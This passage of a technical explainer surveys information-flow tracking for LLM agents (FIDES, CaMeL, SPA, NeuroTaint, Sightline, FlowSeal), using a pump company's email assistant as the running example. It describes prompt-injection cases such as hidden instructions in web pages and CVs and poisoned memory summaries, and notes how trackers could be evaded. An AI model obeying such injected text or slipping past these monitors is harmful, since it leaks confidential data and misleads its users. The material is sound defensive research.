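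Noninterference, a stronger rule, requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on the secret. Suppose the assistant visits the website of a temporary-staff agency only when an absence is medical. The visit transmits no text from the personnel note, but an agency that knew this pattern could infer that someone was ill. A monitor would see one ordinary web request. Finding the leak would require comparing this run with one in which the manager was on holiday and the assistant made no request.

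A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that it can check. For example, it could block every action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read anything secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive and aim for a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets and so look the same to an outsider. Write this as d₁ ≈ d₂, and let g be the combined effect on the data of the particular actions the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires:

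if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

The actions therefore can't copy a secret to a place where an outsider can see it. But the formula holds the sequence of actions fixed, so it doesn't cover what an outsider might infer from the agent's choice of actions. It also leaves out clues such as timing.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) objects to noninterference because useful agents violate it on purpose. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests has to tell people when its user is free. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak counts against the agent only if the reference agent wouldn't leak the same information. If a stranger's email tricks the assistant into sending the calendar, the leak is acceptable because a genuine meeting request would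 have revealed the same information. The agent fails if the email also gets it to send a password-reset code.

Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that one simple defence always meets this standard under certain assumptions, including that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call. The monitor must withdraw every tool that an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and must never give the tools back. If it withdrew the email tool only after the agent had read a malicious email, the agent could obey the email before losing the tool.

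This defence would stop the pump assistant from doing its job, since it has to read the customer's email before replying. Dongol's standard also doesn't cover accidental leaks. If the assistant's own plan copies the mention of the surgery into the reply, the reference agent does the same, so the leak isn't a violation under that standard.

### Where labels get lost

Complete mediation becomes more demanding when the check has to follow information instead of files. The software around the agent has to ensure that:

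- every source attaches a label before its data enters the context;
- everything the model writes takes the join of the labels in its context, unless the software can show that some of the data had no influence;
- labels cover the agent's choices, such as which tool it calls, as well as its text;
- labels stay with the data in long-term memory and in messages between agents;
- every sink checks the label before releasing anything.

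Sources can be hard to label correctly. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but they point out that someone may have shared it more widely, in which case the label is too restrictive. A label that is too permissive is more dangerous. If the personnel department saves the note in a folder that the software treats as public, the note enters the context with a public label and none of the later checks will stop it.

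*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes three kinds of flow that can escape a tracking system. One is explicit content propagation, in which the information itself reaches the sink, perhaps in different words. In the paper's example, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note "in polished analyst language" and include it in its report. The report then reveals the patient's cancer and treatment without quoting the note. The conservative rule for the model's output covers this case.

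In implicit control influence, untrusted text changes what the agent does, but its content doesn't have to appear in the result. For example, a poisoned search result contains the instruction that company procedure requires the agent to submit its findings to an outside address before running any code. The agent then makes a web request it would not otherwise have made. The decision to call the tool needs a label, as does any copied text, so that a rule can block actions prompted by untrusted text.

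In asynchronous provenance reuse, an agent saves information to memory and uses it later. For example, an agent might save a confidential revenue forecast, then retrieve it three days later and put the figure in a report. If the software kept labels only during the first session, the saved forecast no longer has its label.

When text is summarised for an agent's memory, the summary may suggest the wrong source, which can do more damage than losing the source label. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page with an instruction to "resume workflow PM-A011" when the agent later sets up a monitor. The agent's memory software rewrites this as the user's own workflow, so in a later task the agent treats a stranger's instruction as something its user wanted.

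Xu and colleagues had several small, now old models write such memories. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, the task set Palumbo and colleagues used to test FORGE, 96% to 100% of the malicious memories presented outside content as if it came from the user or had the user's approval. Far fewer led to a harmful action straight away. With one model, 99% of the memories had lost their true source, but only 8% of the attacks succeeded.

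Writing the source into the memory's text didn't solve the problem. In a test of 30 invented attacks, with memories written by Llama 3 8B, every attack succeeded with or without such notes. Xu and colleagues instead keep the source in a separate field that the model can't edit. Before a risky action, ordinary code finds the memories that support it and uses the trust level of the least trusted one. None of the test attacks passed this check when the records were correct. When the researchers forged 10% of the user confirmations, about 9% of the attacks succeeded.

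These experiments concern trust, but secrecy labels can be lost in the same way. The pump assistant might save "usual contact unwell until spring" as a fact about the customer's account. Unless the memory software also saved the list of permitted readers, an assistant could include that fact in an email months later, when the personnel note was no longer in the context.

### Hiding text from the model that makes the plan

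With the conservative rule alone, reading one untrusted or confidential document affects everything the agent writes afterwards. FIDES and another 2025 system, CaMeL, reduce the problem by keeping such text out of the main model's context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both designs to Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

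In FIDES, the planner is the part of the software that runs the main model and decides what happens next. If the pump company used FIDES, answering the customer might go like this:

1. The main model starts with the sales manager's request, which is trusted and contains no secrets.
2. It calls the tool that reads the customer's email. The email is untrusted, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the main model only a name for it, such as `#read_email_0.body`.
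3. It opens the price list. The list is public and trusted, so the main model can read it directly.
4. It opens the personnel note. The note has a stricter label than the context, so FIDES stores it in another variable.
5. To find out whether the customer wants a price, the main model sends a question and the email's variable to a separate model that has no tools. It can require the answer to be yes or no. FIDES gives the answer the email's label and also records that it is only a yes or no.
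6. The main model asks the separate model to draft a reply and passes the draft's variable to the email tool. FIDES inserts the text, checks the labels on the tool call, the recipient and the message, and then sends or blocks it.

The customer is a permitted reader of a draft written from only the email and the price list, so the assistant can send it. If the separate model also used the personnel note, FIDES would block the draft. Hiding the note therefore lets the assistant send the price even after opening the note, which the basic rule would not allow.

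The colleague's name is still a problem because it comes from the note. FIDES can treat short, fixed kinds of answer more leniently, since a yes or no carries only one bit of information. The company could write a policy that releases a name chosen from a fixed list of sales staff, which would be a form of declassification. But the limit applies to each answer, so a long series of yes-or-no questions could still reveal a lot.

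If the customer's email contains a hidden instruction to attach personnel notes, the main model never reads it. The separate model reads it but has no tools to open or send the notes. The separate model can still write a bad reply. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells it to produce an empty summary.

According to the FIDES paper, the main model proposes a tool call, and ordinary code compares the labels with the policy before running the call. This contradicts Shim and colleagues, who claim that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model, which would make the system vulnerable to persuasion.

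CaMeL makes the whole plan in advance. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain that a privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a program. At the pump company, the program might read the email, look up a price, get the name of the covering colleague and send a reply. A separate model interprets the email and the note while the program runs, but it can't change the program. The privileged model never receives what the tools return.

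Each value in CaMeL carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks these records against a policy for that tool. One policy might limit who can receive personnel information, and another might require a payment's account number to come from a trusted source. The payment policy matters because an attacker can do harm without changing the agent's plan. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the attacker only has to change the account number on it.

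FIDES and CaMeL can therefore protect confidential information, but only if the company supplies suitable labels and policies. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's guarantees depend on someone writing each tool's policy correctly. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, such systems also rely on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy.

### Results on AgentDojo

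Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. The completion rates here are for runs without an attack, averaged over the four AgentDojo settings:

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, policy switched off | 21 | 61% |
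| FIDES with policy | 0 | 50% |

The hidden variables prevented most of the attacks, but stopping the rest required the policy. Without it, the main model could open a variable, read the malicious text and carry on as usual. With a policy, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same protection. Many of the remaining failures were by design, such as those on several banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

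OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that is also old now, handled the variables better and raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Current models would presumably do better still, and the policy check works the same way with any model.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its policy, which Costa and colleagues reduced to zero after checking by hand. They excluded attacks that the software had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed the agent's text without redirecting the agent or revealing confidential data. So no attack broke the policy, but an attacker could still interfere in ways it didn't forbid.

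The test was also mainly about hijacking. The policies included confidentiality rules, but every attack relied on an injected instruction. FIDES hid data from the main model only when the data was untrusted, not when it was confidential. The figures are good evidence that labels can stop a stranger's email from taking over an agent, but they don't show how often FIDES would prevent an assistant from accidentally mentioning a colleague's operation.

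Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, also fixes its plan before reading any outside text. It checks secrecy and trust labels throughout the plan before running it. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the label checks reduced task completion from 53% to 29%.

The researchers also created a version of AgentDojo in which later requests depend on earlier ones. SPA stores each result with its label and gives the planner only a description of it, so a malicious invoice saved on Monday is still untrusted when the user asks the agent to pay it on Tuesday. In this version, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. When the agent needed an earlier result and it was available, SPA retrieved it about 90% of the time, so the agent could still use its memory.

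### Tracing a flow after the run

Cai, Wen and Tang's tool, NeuroTaint, examines the record of a finished run for signs that information from a source reached a sink, instead of assuming that everything in the context did. This should produce fewer false alarms than the conservative rule, but NeuroTaint has to recognise reworded information.

NeuroTaint starts with the evidence that is easiest to check. It adds a unique marker to the data from each source and looks for that marker in outgoing messages. If the marker is missing, it looks for shared strings of text and then compares meanings, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. It also compares the message with parts of a long document separately, so that unrelated text doesn't hide a single leaked sentence.

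If none of this reveals a connection, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same tool call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports a flow. To track information through memory, it saves each label with the stored text and restores the label in later sessions.

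The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 open-source agent frameworks. Information flowed from source to sink in half of the scenarios. They compared it with FIDES, which they ran as a detector:

| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or nearly copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
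| Influence on the agent's choices | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other real flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow | 200 | 16 | 106 |

The usual summary of such results is F1, which combines recall, R, with the share of alarms that are real, P:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

NeuroTaint scored 0.928. FIDES scored 0.522, below the 0.667 that a detector would have scored by flagging all 400 scenarios. This probably has more to do with how FIDES was tested than with how it was designed to work. Cai, Wen and Tang treated it as a detector of paths between labelled tools. It raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 missed flows. If FIDES had applied its conservative rule throughout a run, it should not have missed a flow just because the model reworded the text.

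The 106 false alarms are easier to believe, since a system that treats everything in the context as a possible influence on the output will flag many harmless messages. The poor result on flows between sessions also points to a real gap, because the FIDES design doesn't specify how to preserve labels in an agent's long-term memory.

NeuroTaint scored high on a benchmark that its developers designed around the three kinds of flow it looks for. Most of the 13 flows it missed involved text that the agent had reworded repeatedly or retrieved from memory. The researchers also left out some kinds of deliberate disguise, such as lookalike characters. An attacker who got the agent to encode a secret might therefore evade NeuroTaint's comparisons, but a conservative label would still apply.

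NeuroTaint's recall fell from 94% in the main test, where the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, to 55% when they ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Cai, Wen and Tang suggest that the stronger model often refused to go along with the attack, so there was no flow to find even though the benchmark still counted one. The results don't separate those refusals from flows that NeuroTaint missed.

NeuroTaint also doesn't block anything, because its check, which takes a quarter of a second on average, runs after the agent has finished. By then the customer may already have the email. A company could still run the check on trial tasks before deployment to find out which sources lack labels and where the agent's memory loses them.

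## What tracking costs in useful work

Under the conservative rule, an agent's output becomes harder to share as the agent reads more, because each document can add restrictions to everything the agent writes afterwards. Whether tracking is practical depends on how much legitimate work this label creep blocks, and how much of that work engineers can recover without leaking secrets.

### Ten steps at the pump company

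Suppose the assistant handles the customer's order over two days, and the software checks only whether each recipient is a permitted reader. The price list, the customer's email and the personnel note have the same permitted readers as before.

| Step | What the assistant does | Who may read its output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the sales manager's request | Anyone | |
| 2 | Opens the price list | Anyone | |
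| 3 | Opens the customer's email | Customer, sales manager | |
| 4 | Emails the customer a price for forty pumps | Customer, sales manager | Sent |
| 5 | Opens the personnel note | Sales manager | |
| 6 | Emails the customer the covering colleague's name | Sales manager | Blocked |
| 7 | Emails the customer the public delivery terms | Sales manager | Blocked |
| 8 | Saves "Customer wants forty pumps" to the account record | Sales manager | Saved with this label |
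| 9 | Reports to the sales manager | Sales manager | Delivered |
| 10 | Next day, opens the record and emails the customer to confirm the quantity | Sales manager | Blocked |

The name in step 6 comes from the note, but sharing it would do no harm. The delivery terms in step 7 have nothing to do with the note. By step 10, the assistant can't tell the customer how many pumps she wants, even though she gave the company that number herself. The second day's session started with an empty context, but the saved record brought the strict label back. Label creep carries over from one session to the next unless memory drops the labels, which would create a security hole.

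The assistant could have avoided the block in step 7 by sending the delivery terms before it opened the note. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* presents PRUDENTIA, an agent that takes the policy into account when it plans. PRUDENTIA completed more tasks and relied less on human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without planning around them. But no plan could avoid step 6, because the assistant has to open the note to find the name.

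### The cost with a current model

The conservative rule halved an ordinary agent's task completion on AgentDojo, but that test used an old model. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of useful work with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Its system tracks labels through the shell, the command line on which agents run programs, by monitoring which files and websites each command actually reads and combining only their labels. The paper compares this system with a naive version that treats the result of every shell command and file read as both untrusted and confidential.

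The agents attempted 17 office tasks, such as managing email and calendars, and 89 command-line tasks, three times each. Nobody was available to approve a blocked action.

| Protection | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| Naive tracking | 35.3% | 21.3% |

Both kinds of tracking stopped every prompt injection that reached the model, even though the test gave the attacker full control of the model's output from that point on. FLOWSH recovered much of the work that naive tracking lost by ignoring files that a command never opened.

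The remaining losses were all in office tasks that needed both untrusted and confidential data. FLOWSH completed only 6 of the 27 runs of these tasks (22.2%), compared with all 24 runs in which the data was either trusted or public. In 18 of the 21 failures, it had blocked a network request or a tool call. The pump assistant's job belongs in this group because it involves a stranger's email and a personnel note.

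A company that also worries about accidental leaks should expect to lose more useful work. Like the FORGE rules for the pump company, FLOWSH's policy let an agent send confidential data anywhere as long as the agent had read nothing untrusted. This explains the perfect score on tasks with trusted, confidential data. Kim and colleagues explain how to remove this exception but didn't test the stricter version.

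### Dividing the work among several agents

Each agent has its own context, so a company can slow label creep by giving sensitive files to one agent and outside email to another. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator with no language model to test how much this helps. Each task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The researchers generated over 9,000 tasks and ran them on groups of 5 to 20 agents connected in different ways. Certain calls introduce a high-sensitivity label, and an agent that receives labelled information keeps the label for the rest of the run.

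They define utility loss as:

utility loss = (tool calls that introduce the strict label or run under it) / (all tool calls)

If each of the ten steps at the pump company were one tool call and only the note were sensitive, steps 5 to 10 would count as a 60% loss, although the software blocked only three of them. The measure therefore counts work that a policy might block, which can be much more than it actually blocks.

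Utility loss depended on how directly the agents could communicate. When all messages pass through a coordinator, the coordinator picks up the label from the first sensitive message and adds it to everything it passes on afterwards. Direct links avoid this. Across nine arrangements, the rank correlation between utility loss and density, the share of possible direct links that exist, was −0.96. Denser arrangements therefore lost less utility almost without exception, but the differences were modest. With four sensitive calls out of twenty, a coordinator lost about five percentage points more than an ideal set of direct links, and a ring of agents lost about three points more.

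Adding agents also reduced the loss, but the company has to monitor every link between them. Connecting every pair of *n* agents directly takes n(n − 1)/2 links, so 5 agents need 10 links and 20 agents need 190. Gregory and colleagues found that a random network with about 30% of the possible links could come close to the fully connected one.

Gathering the sensitive tool calls in a few agents reduced the loss of utility in every arrangement. At the pump company, a personnel agent could open the note while a sales agent dealt with customers and sent the delivery terms in step 7. But if the sales agent asked the personnel agent for the colleague's name, the answer would carry the note's label, and the sales agent would be restricted too. Because labels can spread this way, even the ideal arrangement in the simulator lost some utility, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't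 prevent label creep. Their tasks were random, and in several experiments half the tool calls were sensitive, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to what a real office would lose, though the mechanism should be the same.

### Writing the answer again without the secret

Other researchers try to remove labels that the text doesn't deserve. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) test whether the model could have produced the same answer from fewer documents. For the delivery terms in step 7, their method would work like this:

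1. The model writes the email with everything in its context, including the personnel note.
2. The software removes the note and measures how much less likely the model now finds the same email.
3. If the difference is small enough, the model writes a new email without the note.
4. The software discards the first email and gives the second one the label of the documents that remain.

The test in the second step is:

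U(answer, all documents) − U(answer, permitted documents) ≤ λ

U is higher when the answer is more predictable to the model, and λ is the largest drop in U the company will accept. The delivery terms should pass, so the customer could receive them. The colleague's name should fail, because the model can't infer it without the note. The same method could save the order quantity in step 8 with only the customer's restrictions, which would also fix step 10.

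The method is safe because it writes the email again without the note. If the software wrongly decides that the note was irrelevant, the second email may be worse, but it can't contain anything from the note, even when a document contains an injection. This guarantee covers only the text of the email. The decision to drop the note still depends on the note, so an outsider who could observe that decision might learn a little about the note.

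Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2, now a very old model. In a test with invented Social Security numbers and birth dates spread over 14 documents, the method found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of the questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for only 2% of questions with the small version of Llama 2 and 13% with the large one. The method did worse on news articles, where it relaxed 39% to 57% of the labels it could have relaxed, and in 19% to 30% of those cases it left out an article that the answer needed.

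Testing each smaller set of documents takes another model call. With two labels, such as public and secret, there is only one smaller set to test. With separate reader lists for every document, the number of sets can grow exponentially. Costa and colleagues write that FIDES could support this method, but they left it out for simplicity.

### Measuring influence in bits

A cheaper approach is to keep the original answer and estimate which inputs influenced it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, express that influence in bits. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. GIF calculates how far a tiny random change to the numbers for one passage would shift the model's probabilities for the next token:

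GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τsᵢ)

Here τ sets the size of the change, and each sᵢ measures how strongly the probabilities respond to a change in one direction. A passage that barely affects the probabilities scores close to zero.

In one example, a hiring agent reads a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. The untrusted instruction influenced the recommendation far more than the criteria did, which is a sign of a successful attack.

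GIF was worse at identifying leaks. In one test, Štorek and colleagues supplied the location of the malicious or private text and checked whether GIF gave it more weight in runs that broke the policy. Averaged over six models, a run with a violation ranked above a run without one about 91% of the time on AgentDojo, but 75% on a set of web tasks designed to test privacy.

A computer-checked proof shows that GIF doesn't underestimate influence when the change is small enough, but secrets usually involve large changes. Suppose someone asks whether the account manager is on sick leave, and a note makes the model almost certain that the answer is yes. GIF would report almost no influence because a tiny change to the note wouldn't affect the answer, even though a note about a holiday would have changed the answer to no.

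In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this kind of signal fades as the model becomes more confident. When they set GIF to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed only 0.6% to 12.1% of the undeserved labels, depending on the model. GIF is a competing method, and they tested their own implementation of it. However, they also tested an adapted version that was stronger than the original, and the weakness follows from their proof.

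### Following attention

Sightline, their own tool, relies on how information moves through a language model. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, nearly every calculation works on one token position at a time. The exception is attention, which lets each position take in a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions. If no later position gave any weight to the personnel note, a small change to the note couldn't affect the email.

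In practice, the model gives at least a little attention to everything. It can attend heavily to text that it doesn't use, and in principle text that gets very little attention can still determine the answer. Sightline therefore learns which patterns of attention indicate use from examples labelled by three larger language models. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it combines 3,456 measurements of attention into one score for each input.

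The remaining problem is where to set the threshold. Xu, Li and colleagues take one known flow, meaning an input that really did affect an output, from each of *n* groups of related programs and sort the flows by score. To miss at most a share α of real flows, they place the threshold at position *k* from the bottom:

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

With 1,000 groups and a 1% limit, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. Sightline drops the label of any input that scores below the threshold. The limit holds on average if future calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

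Sightline was tested with four small models on prompts from 2,103 groups of open-source programs. At a miss rate of about 1%, it removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious flows, which are inputs that the output doesn't use but whose labels the conservative rule would still attach to it. The best alternative for each model removed 22.4% to 37.7%. Sightline took at most a fifth of a second per call. It was about as accurate when one model read text that another had written, so a company that rents a closed model could run Sightline on an open one alongside it.

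In a smaller test, the researchers replayed 120 steps of a Qwen3-8B agent under attack on AgentDojo and allowed a miss rate of up to 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep and missed 3.9% of the real flows. A policy against acting on untrusted data still stopped all 34 of the attack's tool calls. But AgentDojo's attacks target the agent, not Sightline. An attacker who knew about Sightline might write text that the model uses but Sightline scores low. The limit on misses wouldn't cover such text, because it wouldn't resemble the examples.

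### Deserved labels and missed ones

In the Sightline study, only 12% to 14% of the inputs at the call sites did not reach the output. Of every 100 labels that the conservative rule attached, 86 to 88 were therefore correct, and a perfect tool could remove only the other 12 to 14. At a 1% miss rate, Sightline would remove roughly five to nine of those and wrongly remove about one correct label. Similarly, only 647 of the 3,465 questions (19%) in Siddiqui and colleagues' news test allowed a more permissive label.

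Long-running agents probably have more to gain from better tracking. The Sightline figures come from prompts in which a programmer had deliberately included each input, whereas an agent's context fills up with documents from earlier steps. With better tracking, the pump company could recover steps 7 and 10, but not step 6, because the colleague's name does come from the note. Correctly labeled information can still be harmless, but more precise tracking can't lift the restriction on it, so a person or a program has to decide to release the name.

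Misses also add up over a long run. If each of 20 steps had a 1% chance of losing a label it should have kept, and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

At the 3.9% miss rate from the agent test, it would be about 55%. Real misses tend to cluster, so more runs would have none and some would have several. A miss causes a leak only if the text then reaches the wrong person. But once a saved fact has lost its label, every later message that uses it can go out unchecked.

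A company could remove this risk by using Sightline to choose which documents to leave out, then having the model write a new answer without them, as Siddiqui and colleagues do. This would take an extra model call, but a mistake would make the email worse instead of causing a leak.

### Limiting what an answer can carry

Another approach accepts that the answer depends on the secret and limits how much of the secret can fit into it. It draws on a field called quantitative information flow, which, as Štorek and colleagues explain, measures a leak by how much an observation reduces uncertainty about a secret. An answer with *n* possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits:

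| Answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight sales colleagues | 8 | 3 bits |
| A day in March | 31 | About 5 bits |
| A whole number below one million | 1,000,000 | About 20 bits |
| A free summary of 50 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000⁵⁰ | About 830 bits |

Unlike GIF's estimate, this limit doesn't depend on how the model works. It applies even if an attacker controls the model and uses a secret code, because software outside the model rejects any answer that isn't on the allowed list. FIDES uses the same idea when it treats yes-or-no answers more leniently than free text. The 830 bits are only a maximum, since a summary can't reveal more about the note than the note contains, but a short personnel note would easily fit within it.

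Repeated questions weaken the limit. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32 possibilities, so someone who knows that the account manager returns in March could find the exact day by asking whether he will be back by the 16th and then halving the remaining range with each question. The software would need to cap the total information released about each secret, counting answers across sessions, agents and recipients, because two customers could compare answers. It would also have to count errors and refusals, because a question that can produce "yes", "no" or an error message can reveal up to about 1.6 bits.

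The number of bits also doesn't measure how sensitive an answer is. The answer to "Is he on sick leave?" takes one bit but reveals what the company most wants to hide, while the colleague's name takes three bits and is harmless, so someone still has to choose which questions the agent may answer.

The pump company could send the customer a standard reply with blanks for a price and a name from the sales team. That would give her what she needs, except a personal apology for the two weeks of silence. If the company wants the assistant to read the note and then answer her in its own words, the company has to judge what that answer reveals.

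## Putting a content check inside enforced access

Some engineers leave that judgement to a content check, which determines only whether a particular text may be released. Code outside the model controls when the check runs and which confidential records need protecting.

Google recommends combining the two kinds of safeguard. Díaz and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, call for a "hybrid, defense-in-depth strategy" of deterministic controls and defences based on a model's reasoning. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* quotes two Google employees who want the model to do the reasoning while the infrastructure around it "enforces strict limits". Neither statement specifies who may release confidential information that the limits would block.

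### Releasing information on purpose

In security research, declassification means deliberately releasing protected information. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, point out that some systems would be useless without it. For example, publishing an average salary reveals a little about each person's salary, and a login screen that rejects a password reveals that the guess was wrong. Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

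A policy that covers only one of these can fail. Suppose a shop's software may reveal up to four digits of a credit-card number for each purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits it reveals could ask for different ones with each purchase and collect the whole number.

Controlling who may release information doesn't help much if an outsider can influence that person or program. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, set a stricter standard called robust declassification, under which an attacker can't affect what the system releases or whether it releases anything. They illustrate it with a short program:

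```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here `z` is secret and `y` is public. An attacker who can change `x` controls whether the release happens, and one who can get a different secret copied into `z` controls what is released. If neither is possible, an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who just watches it, so engineers only have to check that the program's normal releases are acceptable.

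An assistant that answers email can't fully meet this standard, because the customer's question prompts the reply. Myers and colleagues therefore let a designer explicitly treat some untrusted input as trusted. The pump company could let a customer's email trigger the release of the covering colleague's name, but not let it select any other fact from the note.

### Release by a rule or by the owner

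A fixed rule can determine what gets released. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tracks labels through a group of agents that share a task. Before an irreversible action, such as sending an email outside the company, ordinary code compares the labels with a list of forbidden combinations. A model can supply evidence, but its explanations can't remove a label.

On four sets of harmful tasks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. It completed 89% to 92% of harmless tasks, compared with 94% to 97% without a defence. But when the researchers disguised the harmful requests with four known jailbreak methods, 19.1% to 32.3% of attacks succeeded. The rules were the same, but SafeFlow relies partly on a model to attach the labels, and the disguises may have caused the model to miss some.

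The owner of the data can also approve a release. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a person's approval for sensitive data covers one exact message to one recipient, based on particular versions of the source files. The approval works once, and the files keep their labels. It also can't replace a missing permission, so a manager who clicks "yes" can't give the assistant a tool it was never allowed to use.

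### How people answer approval requests

Owner approval works only if people read the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic got better evidence from a controlled test. It had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing permission requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

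Other studies also found that few people read requests carefully. Of 16 people surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents, 80 of which involved automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

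Standing rules reduce the number of requests but don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on every action as it came up, while others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

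The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action. The two groups didn't see the same set of requests, so writing rules may not have caused the difference. But a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead among the rule writers.

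Requests that explain the consequences may work better. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The researchers showed 80 volunteers requests in one of four formats:

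| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

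In the last format, the request included a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The improvement over the full log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. The researchers also wrote the statements in advance, and in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

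For the pump company, "This email mentions the account manager's operation, which comes from his personnel note" would be a much better approval request than "Send email?" But volunteers who saw the best request format still approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests. Owner approval is probably best kept for rare cases, so a company needs another way to decide about ordinary messages.

### How FlowSeal decides

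Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, has a model make most of these decisions and asks the owner only when the agent requests permission to share a protected record. Before the agent starts work, the company or the data's owner registers each sensitive record with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it. Software can fill in much of this from email headers and file permissions, so the agent doesn't have to guess what is sensitive.

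All tool calls then go through an interceptor, which is ordinary code. At the pump company, it would work like this:

1. The assistant opens the personnel note. The interceptor looks for registered records in the result and adds any it finds to a list of records that may have influenced the assistant. As a precaution, FlowSeal puts every record registered in advance on this list from the start.
2. The assistant tries to email the customer. The interceptor holds the call and extracts the recipient and the text.
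3. If the recipient were on the trusted list, the email would go out. If she were on the blocked list, it would not. The customer is on neither.
4. The interceptor selects the listed records that the customer isn't authorised to receive. If there were none, it would send the email.
5. It gives those records and the draft to the checker, a separate call to a language model. The checker returns one word, SAFE or BLOCKED.
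6. If the checker blocks the draft, the assistant can rewrite it or ask the owner for permission to share the record.

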